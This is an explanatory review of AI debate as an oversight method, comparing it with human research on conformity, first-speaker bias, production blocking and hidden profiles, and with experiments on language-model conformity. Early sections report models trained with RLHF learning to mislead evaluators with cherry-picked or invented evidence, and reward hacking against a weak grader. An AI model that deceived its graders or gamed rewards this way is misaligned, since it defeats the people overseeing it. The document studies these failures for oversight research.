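# Do conformity and production blocking undermine multi-agent debate as an oversight method?

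## What does it mean to oversee AI by having models debate?

In AI debate, two or more language models argue over a question, and a judge or a voting rule then settles the answer. Some researchers use debate to get better answers from models. Others study it as a form of scalable oversight, which means methods that let a weaker supervisor, human or model, reliably check the work of a stronger AI system. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the oversight version, in which two models argue before a human judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of one model compare answers and revise them until they agreed. Both procedures are called debate, but they differ in what the models are trying to do and in who decides the answer.

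### The feedback problem

Developers train language models partly on judgments of the models' answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model grades the answers instead. With either method, a grader that cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one will reward both, and the wrong one may be easier to produce.

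Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points for programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for reading answers, depending on the reward model, though correctness barely changed. In one of the reading experiments, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write code that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

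Those models had only seven billion parameters, small even then, but the problem persisted in better ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as its only grader. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. This is called reward hacking, where a model learns to score well with the grader without getting better at the task.

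In mathematics, an answer key exposes the problem, but much of the work that people would like to delegate has no such key. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous agent carrying out a quantitative social science research project, whose full output would be very difficult for even an expert to judge directly.

Irving and his co-authors arrived at debate by considering tasks that are progressively harder to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when these are done well. On still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A system could be trained to point out flaws, but its criticism may itself be mistaken, and then someone has to point that out too. The natural limit of this regress is debate, in which competing agents criticise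 each other's arguments until the dispute is reduced to something the judge can settle.

### Agents that seek a shared answer

A grade-school problem from Du and colleagues can illustrate both families. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems does it hold? The answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595.

In multi-agent debate, each agent first answers alone. A program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response, and this repeats for a set number of rounds. In the worked example with two agents, one first answered 595 and the other 225. After reading its peer's solution, the second agent corrected the number of rubies to 140 but also subtracted 35 from the number of emeralds, which gave 560. After one more exchange, it answered 595. Its last message agrees with the other agent's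 total but contains no new arithmetic, so a reader of the transcript cannot tell whether it checked the sum or deferred.

The main experiments used a 2023 ChatGPT model, with three agents debating for two rounds. The groups almost always converged. Du and colleagues remarked that the agents were relatively "agreeable", perhaps because of instruction tuning or training on human feedback. They also noted that prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

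Later work varies nearly every part of this procedure. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct approaches and found no widely accepted definition of the method. The group decides the answer in 52.3% of the approaches, and a designated judge decides it in 39.1%. Among the 97 approaches with an explicit decision rule, 46.4% take a majority vote and 20.6% require consensus.

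Whether a debate has a judge matters a good deal for oversight. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish debate before a judge from methods that rely on round-robin discussion and majority voting. The term "multi-agent debate" is clearest when it covers only protocols in which the agents settle the answer among themselves, by vote or agreement.

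### Opposed debaters before a judge

The game that Irving and colleagues designed, here called adversarial debate, runs as follows:

1. Both agents see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

On the gem question, Alice might answer 595 and Bob 560. Bob claims there are 245 emeralds because the 35 must be subtracted from them too. Alice replies that, under the question's wording, the 35 is subtracted only from the rubies. The judge can then settle the dispute by rereading one clause instead of solving the problem. This helps little with such an easy question, but narrowing a dispute in the same way could matter for a proof thousands of pages long.

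The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly, and training should produce it. They support the claim with an analogy to complexity theory and treat whether it holds for human judges as an empirical question.

Multi-agent debate depends on agents changing their answers, since an agent that never did so could not benefit from its peers. In adversarial debate, an agent that changes its answer loses. In the 2018 paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice may object that her listener's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, but if she switches to Hawaii she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient counterargument to Alaska.

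In the original proposal, both agents choose their answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, which makes it easy to score the judge's decision. Debaters with assigned answers can still be drawn towards agreement. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) required each debater to keep to a coherent line of reasoning, because models fine-tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position and repeat the same content in different words.

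Protocols in both families also differ in when agents write. In a sequential protocol, each agent sees what others said earlier in the same round. In a simultaneous protocol, all agents write at once and see only the previous rounds. Motger and colleagues classified 42.4% of approaches as sequential and 47.0% as simultaneous, with most of the rest mixing the two. Even when agents write simultaneously, one statement has to come first in the transcript, so Carro and colleagues showed their judges each debate in both orders.

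### Consultancy, critics and panels

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for testing whether having an opponent helps. A single expert argues for one of two answers, assigned at random, and the judge asks questions before deciding. A consultant assigned the answer of 560 gems would defend the misplaced subtraction, and no opponent would be there to point it out. The set-up imitates a worst case of RLHF, in which a person depends on one adviser who knows more and may not be honest.

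Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat because the consultant argues for a false answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made this point about their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway, and compared debate with a judge answering the question unaided. The comparison with an unaided judge is the stricter test for a supervisor deciding whether to use debate at all.

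A critic format needs only one proposed answer. In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, a proposer writes a solution, a critic says whether it agrees, both argue their positions, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues gave the critic whatever share of the reward the solver did not win, so a critic could still gain by attacking a correct solution.

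Critics can also help people directly. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found about 50% more flaws in summaries with help from model-written critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics that found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless". The critics also invented some bugs. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

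A panel of judges can replace a single judge. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among randomly chosen judges to counter people's tendency to believe what they want to hear. Carro and colleagues built some panels from three or seven models and others from small groups of people. Each judge read the debate and independently gave an answer and a confidence level. The experimenters then counted the votes, weighted them by confidence, or had the judges deliberate. A panel that deliberates is itself holding a multi-agent debate, so a weakness of multi-agent debate can enter judged debate through the judges.

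The families can also mix in other ways, because whether the debaters cooperate and whether an outsider decides are separate design choices. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a protocol in which two expert models work through their disagreements together and a separate judge gives the verdict. Compared with adversarial debate, the protocol did 6.3% better on average with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones.

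### Where debate could serve oversight

Debate was originally meant for training models. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues in 2026, the solver wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and the program sampled the judge's verdict eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the model can give its answer without a debate. Judging errors during training do lasting harm, above all when the judge accepts a wrong solution, because the reward then reinforces flawed reasoning. Multi-agent debate could also produce training data, and Du and colleagues proposed using the answers a group agrees on for this purpose. No separate judge would check those answers, so a mistake shared by the group could be passed on to the next model.

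Debate could instead help a human reviewer with a single decision. Carro and colleagues had non-experts read short debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They balanced the sample so that about half the readers started with a false belief about the topic. The readers' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

Debate might also help check outputs in everyday use. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. Adding an independent critic would make that person's role closer to a debate judge's. A developer could also run several agents and treat their agreement as evidence that an answer is safe to accept, but this evidence is much weaker if the agents agree because they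 copied one another.

### Two meanings of success

When researchers report that multi-agent debate works, they usually mean that the group's final answer is correct more often than a single agent's, or than a vote among agents that never talked. Du and colleagues reported 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic problems after debate, against 67.0% for one agent. Adversarial debate is instead measured by the judge's accuracy, and in 2024 Kenton and colleagues explicitly distinguished their work from studies that use debate to improve a model's own answers. The debaters' accuracy matters little in adversarial debate, because when roles are assigned, one of the two debaters always argues for a wrong answer.

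A debate can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A group of strong models might get 85% of its answers right but give a supervisor no way to spot the other 15%. A judge might decide well even if one debater defends a falsehood to the end.

For the same reason, a failure found in one family need not appear in the other. When an agent abandons a correct answer because two peers disagree, its group loses a correct vote. Two debaters assigned opposing sides have no majority to join, and they lose if they concede. But a debater rewarded for winning may learn what sways the judge instead of what informs it. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) attributes the contrast to incentives. In its formal model of idealised agents, competing debaters send uninformative messages, while agents that seek consensus keep some information and discard their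 disagreements. Actual judges and critics, however, are often the same kind of language model as the agents in a consensus-seeking group, so only experiments can show whether they also conform to other agents' views.

Research on human groups gives reason to suspect that debate among models can fail in three ways. The first is conformity, in which an agent switches to its peers' answer when it would not have done so if asked again alone. The second is first-speaker bias, in which whoever speaks first may gain extra influence over the final answer. Few studies control for this bias, according to Motger and colleagues. The third is production blocking, in which a group may lose contributions because only one member can speak at a time.

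## How do human groups lose good answers?

Someone who changes their mind in a discussion may have given in to the group or heard a good argument. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch separated these two causes by scripting the other group members to give answers without arguments, on a question that almost nobody gets wrong alone.

### A wrong majority on an easy question

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) asked groups of seven to nine male students to say aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one student in each group was a real subject. The others had agreed beforehand to name the same wrong line on 12 of the 18 rounds. That line was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, which is easy to see. The subject sat next to last, so he heard all but one of the others before he spoke.

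On those 12 rounds, the 123 subjects answered wrongly 36.8% of the time. A control group of 37 students, who wrote down their judgments without knowing anyone else's, erred less than 1% of the time, so conformity accounts for nearly all of the difference.

Subjects varied widely around the average. About a quarter never went along with the majority, and another quarter went along with it on eight or more of the 12 rounds. When Asch gave 19 further subjects 36 rounds with a wrong majority, their error rate stayed roughly level, and nobody who held out for the first eight rounds gave in later.

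In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) also reported that subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Adding more opponents, up to fifteen, made little further difference. Subjects who had one partner giving correct answers made only a quarter as many errors as those facing a unanimous majority. Even when the dissenter chose a line that was more wrong than the majority's, the subjects' error rate was only 9%. But when a truthful partner joined the majority after six rounds, errors rose to about the level of subjects who had never had a partner.

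Judging by these figures, the make-up of a small group of models could matter a lot. Du and colleagues' main experiments used three agents, so one agent could face two opponents but never three. If any agent held out, the others would not have a unanimous group.

Later experiments confirmed the effect, though on average it was weaker than in Asch's. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments that used his line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average error rate was 29%, and in the closest replications it was 25%. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. It was higher in countries where people tend to put the goals of their family or work group before their own. In the American studies, it was also higher when the lines were closer in length, and lower when the majority came from outside the participant's own group.

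Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's line-judgment experiment in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%. Offering money for correct answers lowered it to 25%. On political statements, which have no measurable answer, 38% of responses followed the group. Rewarding accuracy therefore helps, but people still sometimes follow the group when they can clearly see the right answer and are paid to give it.

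### Evidence or approval

When Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, those who had gone along with the majority gave different reasons. Some had quickly concluded, "I am wrong, they are right." Others did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Some took their disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves and tried to hide it.

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two causes of conformity. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is pressure to meet another person's expectations, for instance to gain approval or avoid ridicule. Someone who takes the group's answer as evidence may come to believe it, while someone who only wants approval can give that answer without believing it. Psychologists call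 the first outcome private acceptance and the second public compliance.

Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 students on Asch's line task, with three peers who gave wrong answers on 24 rounds. Students who sat face to face with the peers averaged 7.08 errors in the peers' direction. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and saw lights on a panel that they believed showed the other students' answers. They still averaged 5.92 errors across the 24 rounds, or about one in four, so hiding people from one another removed only a small part of the influence.

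In a third condition, the experimenters kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the members of the five groups that made the fewest errors. The average rose to 12.47 errors, more than half of the possible number. The prize was for accuracy, but it also made the students members of a team, and seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. Each of these conditions had only 13 to 15 students, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. Still, the result suggests that giving agents a shared goal may not be enough to make them careful.

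It is harder to say how much of the conformity in Asch's task is mere compliance. Deutsch and Gerard thought that the errors left in the anonymous condition were largely informational, meaning that subjects trusted the majority as they might trust a measuring instrument over their own eyes, not because they wanted to be liked. But some of their students had not understood that their answers were anonymous. When Asch had 14 subjects write their answers while the majority spoke aloud, errors fell to 12.5%, although nearly all of these subjects assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. Bond and Smith expected less conformity in experiments that hid the subject's answer from the majority, but found no significant difference. Only 14 of their 133 experiments had done this, so they could have missed a real effect.

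To conform for normative reasons, a language model would need something that works like a wish to be liked. Training on human ratings could produce this if raters prefer answers that agree with them. Du and colleagues suspected that such training had made their agents agreeable.

The informational part requires much less. A model only has to treat its peers' answers as evidence, which is often the right thing to do. Suppose that three agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If two of them disagree with the third, the probability that the two are right is

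0.3 × 0.7² / (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.7.

The third agent should switch, and conformity improves its answer. But if one of its two peers copied the other, there is only one independent opinion on each side, and the probability that the peers are right drops to 0.5. Copies of the same model can come close to this case without any copying during the debate, because they tend to make the same mistakes. An agent that counts how many peers disagree with it without allowing for this will give up correct answers too readily, even if it isn't seeking approval.

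### The pull of early speakers

Many of the subjects who went along with the group in Asch's experiments did so even though they suspected the others were "sheep" following whoever had answered first. Economists call a chain of such copying an information cascade, and it can start with one or two people who happened to speak early.

Asch's experiments cannot show how much influence comes from speaking first, because his subjects always spoke near the end and usually faced several opponents at once. His result with one opponent suggests that a single earlier speaker has little influence when the answer is obvious. Earlier speakers can influence people more when the answer is less obvious. Deutsch and Gerard's students made slightly more errors when the experimenter removed the lines before anyone answered, and those who started with this harder version made more errors overall.

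On harder problems, groups do often keep their first answer. Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff reported in 2009 that four-person groups working on mathematics problems settled on the first answer anyone proposed 94% of the time. This figure does not separate the effect of speaking first from the quality of the answer. People who know the answer may speak up sooner, so the first proposal may have been correct. To isolate first-speaker bias, an experimenter has to choose the first speaker at random.

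The evidence is better on how to protect the people who speak later. Deutsch and Gerard asked some students to write down their own judgment before they saw or heard the others'. In the face-to-face condition, this cut the average number of errors from 7.08 to 1.67 when students kept the sheet, and to 2.52 when they signed it and handed it in. In the anonymous condition, some students wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each round, so nobody else could know what they had written. They made 3.90 errors, against 5.92 for students who wrote nothing. Writing down an answer helped even in private, and it helped much more when it left a lasting record.

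A model can favour early speakers without having human psychology. If agents in a sequential protocol treat what they read as evidence, the first answer can influence every later one in that round. Having each agent answer alone first resembles the students' written commitment, but only training would give a model a tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answer.

### Waiting to speak

Conformity makes a group lose answers that its members already had. Production blocking can keep answers from appearing at all, and the evidence for it comes from brainstorming.

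In 1957 the advertising executive Alex Osborn claimed that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone, provided that the group welcomes wild ideas and holds back criticism. Because four people will have more ideas than one, psychologists test this by comparing a group of four who talk with a "nominal group" of four who work separately. They then pool the nominal group's ideas and count each different idea once. In the first such test, in 1958, nominal groups produced nearly twice as many ideas as talking groups. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

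There were several possible explanations. People in a group might free ride, leaving the work to others. They might keep ideas to themselves for fear of what the others would think. Or they might lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out which mattered most.

They first tested free riding. They gave 48 German schoolboys 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". They told some of the boys that their own output would be compared with another individual's, and others that only the total for four people would count. Boys who expected individual assessment produced more ideas. But talking groups under individual assessment averaged 32 ideas, while nominal groups under collective assessment, whose members could free ride, averaged 65. When both kinds of group were assessed individually,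 nominal groups produced 13.3 good ideas and talking groups 3.0. The nominal groups' ideas were no better on average, but they had more good ideas because they had more ideas overall.

Fear of evaluation also had an effect, but it did not explain the gap. Students working alone produced far fewer ideas when Diehl and Stroebe told them that judges or fellow students would assess their performance. On how to improve life in the suburbs, for example, they averaged 31 to 37 ideas instead of 63. If this fear were what held talking groups back, an outside evaluation should hurt people working alone much more than people in groups, who would already feel it. A third experiment, with 64 students, found no reliable difference of this kind, though it was small enough to have missed one. Nominal groups that expected to be evaluated still produced more ideas than talking groups that did not.

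In the last experiment, Diehl and Stroebe put each student in a separate room with a microphone and a panel of four lights. Whenever one student spoke, a light came on in all four rooms. In two of the conditions, students had to wait until no light was on before speaking. Only some of these students could hear the others through headphones.

| Condition | Had to wait | Heard the others | Average ideas per four people |
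|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary talking group | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, with sound | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, no sound | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | No | No | 102.7 |
| Working alone, no lights | No | No | 106.0 |

Waiting cut the number of ideas by about half, whether or not students could hear anyone. The contrast between waiting and not waiting accounted for 96% of the variance between conditions, and the differences among the three waiting conditions were not significant. Each condition had only three groups of four, but the effect was large enough to show clearly.

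The condition without sound is the most informative. Those students could not have been distracted by other people's ideas and knew that the others could not hear theirs, but they lost about as many ideas as students who could hear each other. The groups had not run out of time either, because people in the ordinary groups talked for only 73% of the session.

Diehl and Stroebe suggested that a short wait does so much damage because people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory, and someone who is holding on to one idea cannot develop the next. They also suggested that people working alone feel obliged to fill the time, while group members can relax and let others talk.

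Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe later developed the memory explanation into a theory called SIAM, presented in *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*. It treats having ideas as a search through memory, in which each thing recalled helps to bring up the next. Someone who has to wait may lose their train of thought and have to start another search. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of this research, still identified blocking as the major cause of the loss.

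If waiting is the problem, people should do better when they can all contribute at once. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) combined the earlier experiments and found that the loss was greater in larger groups, where people wait longer, and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them. In electronic brainstorming, members type at the same time and can read each other's ideas on a screen, which removes the wait but keeps whatever stimulation the group provides. This recovers much of the loss. Alan Dennis and Joseph Valacich found in 1993 that twelve people typing together produced more ideas than twelve people working separately, though groups of six did not.

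It is less certain whether sharing ideas helps group members once they no longer have to wait their turn. Stroebe and Diehl reviewed the remedies tried up to then and concluded that even the best had only raised group members to the level they would have reached alone. A later paper in the dispute was titled *Electronic Brainstorming: The Illusion of Productivity*.

A language model may not share this failure. A person keeps thinking while waiting and may forget ideas, whereas a model does nothing between its turns. Its next response depends on the text in its prompt, so waiting changes nothing unless someone adds to that text. A model could still lose contributions if the protocol allows it too few turns or too little space, or if reading the other agents' ideas steers it away from its own. But among Diehl and Stroebe's students, hearing other people's ideas made no reliable difference once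 they had to wait. A model that lost ideas because of what it read would therefore be failing for a different reason, and might need a different remedy.

Diehl and Stroebe advised having people develop ideas separately and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. Du and colleagues' procedure already follows this order.

### Facts that only one member holds

A group can also fail when everyone speaks freely and nobody gives in to pressure. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had people read descriptions of candidates in a mock election and then choose one as a group. In some groups, every member received all the facts. In others, Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that no member could tell from their own sheet which candidate was best. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

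A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong illustrates this with three group members choosing between two candidates. In the table below, each *a* is a point for candidate A and each *b* is a point for B. All points count equally.

| Member | Points for A | Points for B | Choice on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2 | b1, b2, b3 | B |
| Y | a1, a3 | b1, b2, b3 | B |
| Z | a1, a4 | b1, b2, b3 | B |
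| All three pooled | a1, a2, a3, a4 | b1, b2, b3 | A |

Each member sees two points for A and three for B, so all three arrive preferring B. But together they know four points for A. A vote without discussion would be unanimous and wrong. They can find the better candidate only if X, Y and Z each mention the fact that the others lack.

In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups whose members all had the full information chose the best candidate 83% of the time. When the facts were divided among members, the rate fell to 18%. Stasser and Titus argued that discussion favours facts that members already have in common and facts that support their existing preferences.

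Facts that everyone knows come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each member mentions any fact they know with probability 0.4. A fact known to one member then comes up 40% of the time, while a fact known to all three comes up unless all three leave it out, which gives 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. In the example, the group hears on average about 2.0 points for A and 2.4 for B, so the discussion leans towards the worse candidate even though nobody has hidden anything or tried to please anyone. The lean becomes stronger if members also prefer to mention facts that support their first choice.

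Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, studied how the facts that groups discuss affect their decisions. Groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. All three members received the same half of the information, and the experimenters divided the other half among them. The groups spent more of their discussion on the shared half, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much of the unshared half they discussed.

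A group of models could share this failure, even without social motives or memory limits, if its agents held different information and each mentioned only some of it. This cannot happen in the same way when every agent reads the same short question, as in most mathematics tests of multi-agent debate. The risk arises when agents search different documents or inspect different parts of a program. Researchers have given models hidden-profile tasks to test whether they pool their information. A protocol can avoid the problem by copying every agent's full notes into a shared record, if the record is short enough for the agents to use well.

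### When groups beat their best member

Working in a group can still be better than working alone. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues found in 2006 that groups of three to five people could solve a puzzle in fewer attempts than the best of the same number of individuals. The task was to work out which letter stood for which digit by proposing sums and seeing the results in letters. Group members could catch each other's errors, combine partial solutions, and check a good step once somebody proposed it.

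Older studies that Diehl and Stroebe discuss point in a similar direction, with a caveat about time. In one, groups often solved as large a share of problems as their members' abilities allowed, but took longer than they should have. In another, groups playing Twenty Questions finished sooner than individuals, but used more working time when the experimenters added up every member's minutes.

One member who sees the answer to such a task can bring the others round, because people can recognise a correct solution once someone states it. Asch's results are consistent with this. His subjects could also see the right answer, but no evidence could have persuaded the majority, whose members had instructions to ignore it. Without those instructions, the other members would have judged the lines for themselves, and the wrong majority would never have formed. In a hidden profile, by contrast, everyone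 is willing to be persuaded, but nobody can recognise the better choice until somebody shares the missing facts.

Mathematics problems fall between these cases. An agent that can't find a proof may still be able to follow each step of one, so discussion has a good chance of rescuing a correct minority answer. In a long research report whose conclusions depend on hundreds of small judgments, a correct answer may look no different from a wrong one, and the number of agents who support each answer may be the easiest evidence to use. People most need help supervising tasks like the research report.

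## Do language models give up their answers to agree with their peers?

Asch could attribute nearly all the errors in his experiment to conformity because people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. A language model, by contrast, may answer the same question differently the second time, even if nobody has disagreed with it. An agent that changes its answer during a debate might therefore have changed it without hearing from its peers.

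An experiment on conformity needs a self-reflection control, in which the agent reconsiders its answer without seeing its peers' responses. Only answer changes beyond those in the control can count as conformity.

### Asking again without peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this control alongside two forms of debate in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five agents, all copies of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects. They disagreed on 1,048 questions, and the experiment continued with 1,040 of those, or 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent then answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. In the self-reflection condition it saw nothing from its peers, in the stance-only condition it saw the other four agents' answers, and in the full-reasoning condition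 it also saw their reasons.

| Condition | Agents that changed their answer | Accuracy of single agents on disputed questions | Accuracy of the majority vote on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| Self-reflection | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Peers' answers only | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Peers' answers and reasons | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

More than a third of the answers changed under self-reflection, which involved no peers. In 55.1% of the cases where an agent changed its answer in the stance-only condition, it also changed its answer under self-reflection, though not always to the same one. Without this control, an experimenter might have attributed all the stance-only changes to the peers.

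To isolate conformity, Hao and his co-authors looked only at the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer under self-reflection. In 960 of these (29.3%), the agent switched to a peer's answer once it saw what the peers had chosen. In another 487, the agent kept its answer when it saw only the peers' answers but switched to one of them when it could also read the reasons.

The figure of 29.3% may be too high, because each agent went through the control only once. An agent that changes its answer one time in three could keep it in the control and then change it by chance after seeing its peers' answers. Seeing those answers raised the overall rate of change by only ten percentage points. But that difference could be too low, since peers' answers can also stop an agent from making a change it would otherwise have made. Qwen3-Plus, a model from Alibaba, changed 74.1% of its answers under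 self-reflection but only 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers. Running the control several times for each agent would narrow the range between the two estimates.

The control also depends on the wording of the prompt. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when prompted to answer again and 16.7% when prompted to reconsider. The word "reconsider" may suggest that the first answer is wrong. Models differ even more than prompts do. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 11.9% of its disputed MMLU-Pro answers under self-reflection. A conformity rate published without a control for the same model and prompt is therefore hard to interpret.

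### Corrections and new errors

Agents that adopted a peer's answer corrected more errors than they introduced. Of the 960 cases of conformity, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another, for a net gain of 54 correct answers. Self-reflection had a larger net gain of 275, correcting 727 answers and making 452 correct answers wrong. The 487 agents that yielded only after reading reasons introduced slightly more errors than they corrected, with 166 new errors and 146 corrections.

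Peers can correct an agent only if at least one of them is right. Among agents that were wrong and kept their answer under self-reflection, 49.2% had no correct peer, and only 11.3% faced a majority of correct peers. Peer influence looked better when Hao and colleagues allowed for this by comparing agents whose first answers had equal support from peers. Agents that were wrong but had a correct peer adopted the correct answer 33.1% of the time, while agents that were right adopted a wrong answer 24.4% of the time. The agents saw only which option each peer had chosen, so they must have used some knowledge of their own to tell good answers from bad.

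The agents still gave a lot of weight to how many peers backed an answer. In a separate test, the experimenters chose the answers that an agent's four peers would give to 250 questions the agent had answered wrongly.

| Correct peers out of four | Agent's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

A single correct peer helped in few cases when the other three agreed on a wrong answer. The largest improvement came when a second peer was also correct, which meant the wrong answer no longer had a majority. This is bad for oversight because the most valuable contribution may come from the one agent that has noticed a flaw. However, the peers in this test gave no reasons, and a lone peer with a good argument might do better.

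Better individual answers did not lead to better group decisions. Compared with self-reflection, the full-reasoning debate corrected 107 majority votes but made 107 others wrong, so majority-vote accuracy was 77.35% in both conditions. The debate used 57% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

The experimenters also tried to prevent conformity. They used the first round to predict which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer, and gave the top fifth a prompt that encouraged independence. Within that group, harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points, helpful ones by 2.1 points and switches between wrong answers by 5.5 points. Accuracy did not measurably change. The experimenters also used the answer key, which a supervisor who needs the debate would not have, to select agents that were right and at high risk of giving in. With this selection, a similar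 prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points.

These results come mainly from one older model, a single round of exchange and multiple-choice questions. In smaller samples on the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 40 corrections and 39 new errors, and Qwen3-Plus made 39 corrections and 37 new errors. So far there is no sign that conformity in an ordinary debate does much net harm to individual answers, and little sign that it does much good.

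### What an agent still represents after yielding

Asch could ask his subjects whether they believed their answers. A model's account of why it changed its answer is less reliable, so *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examines the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

Each question required an unstated intermediate step. To name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, for example, a model has to get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid. The agent first answered alone, and only agents that answered correctly continued. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent had to answer again. Neither Spain nor Italy appeared in the transcript. If the activations still represented Spain while the agent was answering "Rome", the model was still computing the step that leads to Madrid.

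A model processes text in a series of layers, each passing its activations to the next. A "lens" translates the activations at a middle layer into a ranking of the tokens (words or parts of words) the model is inclined to produce. The older logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to those activations. The Jacobian lens first adjusts for the average effect of the later layers. Ni and Zou counted how often the unstated step ranked among the top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity. They fixed the layers and the main predictions before collecting the test data.

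In another experiment, they hid the agent's first answer before asking again. This table shows the readings for agents that yielded, in percentage points above the reading for the unrelated entity.

| Model | Yielded, own answer visible | Yielded, own answer hidden | Original step, own answer visible | Original step, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 85 | 43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 24 | 37 |
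| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 22 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 3 | 25 |

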